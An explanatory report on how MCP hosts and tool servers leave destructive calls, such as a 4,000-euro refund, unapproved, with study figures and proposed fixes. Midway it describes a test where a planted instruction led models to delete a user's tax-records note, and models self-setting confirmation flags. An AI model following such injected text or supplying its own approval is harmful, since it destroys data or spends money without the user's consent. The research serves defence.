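No person approved the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the run was automated. But a refund can go out unapproved even with an employee at the screen, because the tool's publisher may assume that the host will ask the employee for approval, while the host's maker assumes that the tool will. In November 2026, Yao and colleagues measured how often this happens in MCP software by reading the code of both tool servers and hosts.

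The layers can also contradict each other, as when the host allows a refund that the payment company refuses. These conflicts are usually less dangerous because somebody has looked at the call, but they can leave a customer waiting for a 40-euro refund.

### Two places to ask a person

The host can show the employee an approval prompt before it forwards a call. This works with every tool, whatever its publisher has written, and the tool server receives nothing about the call until the employee agrees. Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show such prompts and always let a person deny a call, but it requires neither.

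The tool server can also ask, through elicitation. Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a question about the larger refund works like this:

1. The client sends the refund call. Its metadata declares whether the host can relay questions to the user, and the client has to repeat this declaration on every request.
2. The server holds the refund and returns a question instead of a result:

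```
{ "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_refund": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Refund 4,000 euros on order 4417?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } }
        } } } } }
```

3. The host shows the question and makes clear which server it comes from.
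4. The employee accepts, declines or closes the window. MCP treats the last two as different answers, so a server can offer an alternative after a refusal and ask again later if the employee only closed the window.
5. If the employee accepts, the client sends the refund call again with the answer attached. The server checks the answer and makes the refund.

The server can also send the employee to a web page, and it must do so to collect passwords and payment credentials. "Accept" then means only that the employee agreed to open the page, so the server has to check whether they finished there.

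In earlier versions of MCP, a server could send the user a question over the open connection while a call was still running. The July version no longer supports this, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*. Publishers whose servers ask questions this way therefore have to change their code when they adopt the July version.

If the client hasn't declared support for elicitation, the server isn't allowed to send a question and has to decide alone. It can refuse the refund, which engineers call failing closed, or make the refund anyway, which is failing open. MCP requires servers to handle this case but lets them choose how. The July version includes a standard error for a missing client capability, listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which a server can use to give its reason for refusing.

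The server also can't tell what happened on the host's side. It receives the same call whether an employee approved it or nobody looked.

### What tool servers do by themselves

Yao and colleagues sort destructive tools into five tiers by the confirmation that the server provides. For the refund tool, the tiers would look like this:

| Tier | What the server does before a refund | Estimated share of destructive tools |
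|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and it doesn't declare the tool destructive | 70% |
| T1 | Declares the tool destructive but doesn't ask | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself, such as confirm=true | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the employee, but makes the refund anyway if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools therefore have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval: 82 to 95%). The split of these tools between the first two tiers is much less certain.

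The estimate comes from 1,000 code repositories in the official registry. The researchers used a program to flag possibly destructive tools, then had two language models label 366 of them. Of those, 269 proved destructive. In the 40 repositories whose tools the researchers listed in full, the program failed to flag 83% of the destructive ones. The shares above correct for this, but the correction depends on just those 40 repositories.

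The tier labels are fairly reliable. Two human annotators chose the same tier as the models for 58 of 60 tools. Under the annotators' narrower view of what counts as destructive, about 12% of the tools labeled destructive would lose that label.

The apparent safeguard in the T2 tools doesn't require a person to take part. In one set of tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set confirm=true on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for confirmation. This did no harm because the user had requested the deletion, but the flag didn't make the call any safer.

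Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation, and Yao and colleagues read all 36. They found 168 tools that by default ask the user before a destructive action. When the host can't relay the question, 100 of these tools accept a flag from the model instead, 30 go ahead and 38 refuse. So about three quarters of the tools can run without an answer from a person.

### What hosts do by default

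Yao and colleagues traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in 41 open-source hosts, of which 25 are applications and 16 are kits for building agents.

| What the host does by default | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Prompts before ordinary MCP calls (among them VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed) | 7 |
| Decides from the publisher's hints (Codex CLI) | 1 |
| Has a classifier decide (Qwen Code) | 1 |
| Has no approval step | 32 |

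The last row covers all 16 kits and 16 of the 25 applications, including the coding agent Cline and the workflow platform n8n. Only 6 of these 32 hosts show a tool server's questions to the user by default. On the other 26, a refund tool that asks for confirmation but goes ahead when it can't get an answer would pay out the 4,000 euros without anyone seeing the question.

The 39 hosts that ignore the destructive hint either prompt the user regardless of it or never prompt. So when a publisher labels the refund tool honestly and relies on the host to prompt, the label usually has no effect.

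Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined many more applications in less detail. They collected 1,723 applications from GitHub and used a language model to classify their code. They found that 37.2% had a step that blocks a call until the user approves it. This is close to the 32% (8 of 25) of popular applications that have a rule-based approval step by default. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Majeed and colleagues counted any application whose code contained such a step, even if the user had to switch it on.

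More of the applications (77.2%) have a list where the user enables or disables tools in advance. Like a broad scope, the list allows every refund once an employee has enabled the refund tool. A fifth of the applications have neither an approval step nor such a list.

Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each application and checked whether anyone would have to approve the call. In 60.7% of the pairs, nobody would. The host prompts the user in 31.9%, Qwen Code's classifier handles 3.9%, and the tool server prompts the user in 2.9% and refuses the call in 0.4%. Since 64% of the applications have no approval step, the publishers' safeguards together reduce the unapproved share by only about three percentage points.

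The 60.7% figure depends heavily on which hosts are included. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered it to 47.5%, though the researchers had to rely on documentation for how those products behave. Adding the 16 development kits instead raised it to 74.9%, which probably overstates the danger, since a developer may add an approval step to the finished application.

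The study also counts pairs rather than calls, so a little-used chat program counts as much as VS Code. Users can also change the defaults by switching prompts on or clicking "always allow". AI agents did the tracing, although a second agent checked 20 of the hosts and reached the same result each time. The study is good evidence of what software does when nobody changes the settings, but it can't show what share of real deletions and payments happens without approval.

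The study tested whether the missing prompts matter, using a small tool server that stores notes. A user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one. The list contained a planted instruction to delete a second note, "tax records 2025". The test covered five inexpensive models in four development kits, none of which prompts for approval by default. One model never deleted the tax records, while the other four deleted them in 479 of 960 runs.

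When the server only labelled its delete tool as destructive, all 180 attempts to delete the tax records succeeded. When it required a confirmation flag, models often supplied the flag without being told to, and most of those deletions succeeded too. With these settings, only the model's own judgement protected the file, though more capable models may well resist the planted instruction better.

### Why each side waits for the other

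Yao and colleagues quote the developers of a tool server for QGIS, a mapping program, who set it to skip its own confirmation step by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". A server for Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, goes ahead by default if the host can't relay its request for confirmation.

Many makers of development kits, in turn, leave approval to the application developer. Of the 16 kits, 12 offer an approval option or a place to add one, but it is off by default in all 12. A developer who doesn't look for the option may believe that the kit or the tool server handles approval.

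Each choice makes some sense by itself. If the publisher and the host both ask, users get two annoying prompts, and a kit's maker can't know which tools a developer will connect. But together, these choices let a drop-database tool from the official registry delete the database in Cline without asking, even though it is supposed to ask first.

AWS's *Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway* tells server developers to write a fallback for hosts that can't relay questions, "such as using default values or skipping the operation", but doesn't settle which to use. For a refund, a default of "yes" would pay out the money, while skipping the operation would not.

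Yao and colleagues favour fail-safe defaults, a principle of computer security that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. A component that can't get confirmation should refuse. They also advise configuring an approval step in the application, since the tools developers connect to rarely provide one.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help scientists run large computations. Agents don't need approval to read, or to edit inside the user's own workflow and data folders. They need the user's approval for any other write in the home directory, because they could otherwise edit their own permission settings. These rules didn't require tool publishers to label anything, but the platform's operators control every agent on it, and few organizations have that much control over their own software.

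### What a change on either side would achieve

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if everyone on one side changed their defaults. The table gives the results for the 25 applications. Its last column covers tools that the search program flagged but turned out not to be destructive.

| Default | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Harmless flagged tools for which the user gets a prompt |
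|---|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the hints mark a tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Universal support for elicitation would change little, because so few tools have a question to relay.

Prompting for every tool that isn't labelled read-only or non-destructive would work far better. This cautious default needs no new standard because MCP already describes it. The remaining 5.4% (at least 10.6% with the tools the search program missed) are tools labelled safe. A host could catch some of these by skipping the prompt only for tools labelled read-only, but this would add prompts for things like internal notes.

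The drawback is the rise from 32.5% to 82.6% for harmless tools, and the real increase may be larger because that column leaves out most ordinary lookups, which the program didn't flag. A host that followed this rule would also prompt for every lookup whose publisher hadn't filled in the hints. Excluding the largest publisher, about half the registry's tools have no hints. People who answer many prompts soon approve nearly everything. In this study, an approved refund is one that somebody could have stopped, and Yao and colleagues don't measure whether users read what they approve.

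Failing closed would prevent every unapproved destructive call, but only because 71.0% of the pairs would stop working. This explains much of publishers' behaviour. If the developer of the refund tool switched to failing closed alone, the tool would break for most customers, who could then choose a competitor's tool that doesn't ask for approval. Host makers face a milder version of the same problem, since a prompt requires only a click from the user.

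The host is the better place for a default approval step because it can always reach the user, if there is one, and its prompt covers tools whose publishers never considered whether approval was needed. That doesn't mean the host should also set the risk level. It can prompt for every action without rating any of them, but to prompt less often it needs information from the publisher or the shop.

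### Letting the host declare that it asked

Some of the refusals in the last row would be pointless. Gemini CLI, for example, prompts before each MCP call but can't relay elicitation requests. An employee would approve the 4,000-euro refund at that prompt, and a server that fails closed would then refuse it because its elicitation request went unanswered. Across all 41 hosts, 14.4% of the pairs would end this way.

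Yao and colleagues propose a new capability with which a host declares that it obtains human approval. The refund tool could then follow a simple order:

```
if the host declares human approval:        make the refund
otherwise, if it can relay a question:      ask the employee
otherwise:                                  refuse
```

MCP clients already declare their capabilities on every request, so this would fit naturally there. The order would also spare employees a second prompt in hosts such as VS Code, which shows its own prompt and also passes on the server's requests for user input (elicitation).

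The proposal wouldn't help hosts that have no approval step. If every tool failed closed, the server would refuse in 79.4% of the pairs across all hosts, or 65% after subtracting the 14.4% in which the host had already asked for approval. Host makers would have a reason to add an approval prompt, though, because more tools would then work on their hosts.

The server would have to trust the host, much as hosts now have to trust a publisher's hints. Servers already have to do this with elicitation. Several sample clients in AWS's documentation print the server's question and then accept it in code. This is harmless in a demonstration, but if a developer copied the code unchanged, the server would receive a "yes" to every question with no person involved.

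The capability would also need a precise definition. An employee may have clicked "always allow" a month ago, or a classifier may have approved the call. If either counted as human approval, the refund tool would skip its own request for confirmation when a person should check the amount.

### Conflicts over one refund

With the refund on order 4417, the layers could disagree in several ways:

| Conflict | What happens | What it costs |
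|---|---|---|
| The host allows the refund, the payment company refuses it | No money moves. If the host supports step-up authorization, the employee can grant the missing permission | The customer waits, or gets nothing if the host can't show the request |
| The tool server wants to ask, the host can't relay the question | A server that fails open makes the refund, and one that fails closed refuses | Either 4,000 euros without approval, or a tool that doesn't work in this host |
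| The host and the tool server both ask | The employee answers twice | Time, and probably less attention to the second question |
| The host asks and the employee agrees, but the server can't ask and fails closed | The server refuses | The employee's approval was useless |
| The host blocks a refund that the tool server calls safe | The call never leaves the host | A customer who is owed 40 euros may not get them |

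In the first and last rows the stricter party wins without any rule to say so. Each layer in the call's path can stop it, but none can make another let it through. With a gateway in the path, the outcome is

```
result = max( host, gateway, tool server, payment company )

where  allow < ask < refuse
```

The publisher's hint and the shop's sensitivity label aren't in this formula, because neither can hold a call. They affect the result only if the host or the gateway applies them.

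### When the stricter rating wins

Always following the strictest rating has an obvious attraction. A dangerous refund goes out unchecked only if every party has underrated it. Suppose four layers each miss 20% of dangerous calls and hold 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent:

```
dangerous calls that all four miss:             0.20⁴     = 0.16%
harmless calls that at least one layer holds:   1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%
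```

The rule greatly reduces the misses but nearly quadruples the false alarms. Real layers would miss more dangerous calls than this because their mistakes aren't independent. If the host, the gateway and a classifier all rely on the publisher's description, one misleading description can get a dangerous call past all three.

The rule also lets the most cautious party decide. A publisher who marks every tool destructive, or leaves the hints blank, would force an approval prompt for each 40-euro refund, even if the shop had decided that such refunds don't need one. The shop pays for those refunds, so the publisher has little right to overrule it.

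When no person is present, "ask" has to become either "allow" or "refuse". Codex CLI can run without a user, and when Yao and colleagues tested it that way, it refused every deletion because nobody could approve one. Refusing is the safe choice, but if a shop's agent answered complaints overnight, all the small refunds would still be waiting in the morning.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a different order, in which rules that deny an action come first and nothing overrides them. Rules that allow an action come second, and a person decides whatever is left. Here, the shop's rule allowing refunds of up to 100 euros removes the prompt that the publisher's label would have caused, but a ban on refunds to a different card still applies.

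This seems better for the shop than always taking the strictest rating, provided that only the right party can write the allow rules. The shop should be able to waive a prompt that protects its own money, but not one that the payment company requires to protect itself or the cardholder. In practice the shop can't waive the payment company's prompt, because the payment company enforces it at its own API. The publisher should be able to add a prompt by default, but the shop should be able to remove it.

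### Tying an approval to the exact action

Whichever layer asks, the answer is worth little if the employee approves one action and the software carries out another. In many coding agents, the agent itself writes the text of the approval prompt. An employee might read "Refund the customer for order 4417" and click "approve" while the call behind it contains 4,000 euros. Attackers can also target the approval step itself, as Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) demonstrate in *Approve What, Exactly?*

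Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, adapts a principle from digital signatures, where the signer must see exactly what the signature covers. A separate program, the mediator, sits between the agent and everything it can act on:

1. The mediator intercepts the call itself and works out what it would do, without relying on the agent's description.
2. It shows the employee the result, here the order number and the amount.
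3. When the employee approves, it stores a hash of the call, a short code that changes if any part of the call does.
4. Before anything runs, it computes the hash again and refuses if the two differ.

If someone swaps the 40-euro refund for the larger one after the click, the comparison fails:

```
approved:  hash( refund, order 4417,   40.00 EUR )
proposed:  hash( refund, order 4417, 4000.00 EUR )     → refuse
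```

Payment law has a similar safeguard, a single-use code that becomes invalid if the amount changes. Elicitation needs one too, because the client sends the approved refund as a new request. The tool server should check that this request still contains the amount the employee saw. MCP lets the server attach state to its question for the client to return unchanged. The developer could store the approved amount there, with a signature so that nobody can alter it undetected.

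The hard part of Weng's design is the first step, because a shell command doesn't plainly state its effect. The prototype keeps a list of trusted programs and marks any command that it can't analyse as uninspectable, which forces a prompt. Weng tried it on two public collections of commands:

| Commands | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary programs | 90.0% led to a prompt, 10.0% passed without one |
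| 28,798 examples of normal use | 87.0% counted as uninspectable |

Every abuse that passed used a program on the trusted list. A shorter list would stop more abuse but cause even more prompts, and Weng doesn't think a mediator that only reads commands can avoid this tradeoff. The prototype covers only the analysis and the hash comparison. Weng assumes that the agent can't bypass the mediator or alter what it displays, but didn't build either protection.

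The first step is much easier for the refund tool because the call already includes the order and the amount. A developer could adopt the hash without most of the extra prompts.

Even an unchanged call can have a different effect by the time it runs. Suppose the refund tool accepts "the customer's latest order" instead of an order number. An employee approves the refund when the latest order is worth 40 euros, but the customer places another for 4,000 euros before the call runs. The hash still matches because the call hasn't changed, so the shop refunds the 4,000-euro order by mistake.

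*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem stale consent and presents EffectGuard to address it. EffectGuard runs the action as a trial to find out what would change, asks the user to approve that effect, and checks just before the real run that the effect hasn't grown. In a test with 1,377 calls proposed by language models, approvals tied to a tool, a session or the arguments let through a harmful broader effect 7.8% of the time, while EffectGuard let none through.

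The test environments are built around data that changes, so 7.8% doesn't estimate how often this happens elsewhere. EffectGuard also needs to preview an action without carrying it out, and MCP has no standard way to do that. The developer can avoid the problem in this example by making the tool accept only order numbers.

Even with separate approval of each effect, several permitted actions can add up to something the user has forbidden. The agent might copy a customer's details into a shared folder and later send a supplier a link to that folder. The shop allows both steps, but together they give the customer's data to an outsider. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes keeping a record of earlier steps, so that the prompt for each new action can show their combined consequence. If an agent split a large refund into payments of 25 euros, the fortieth prompt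 would show the employee a total of 1,000 euros.
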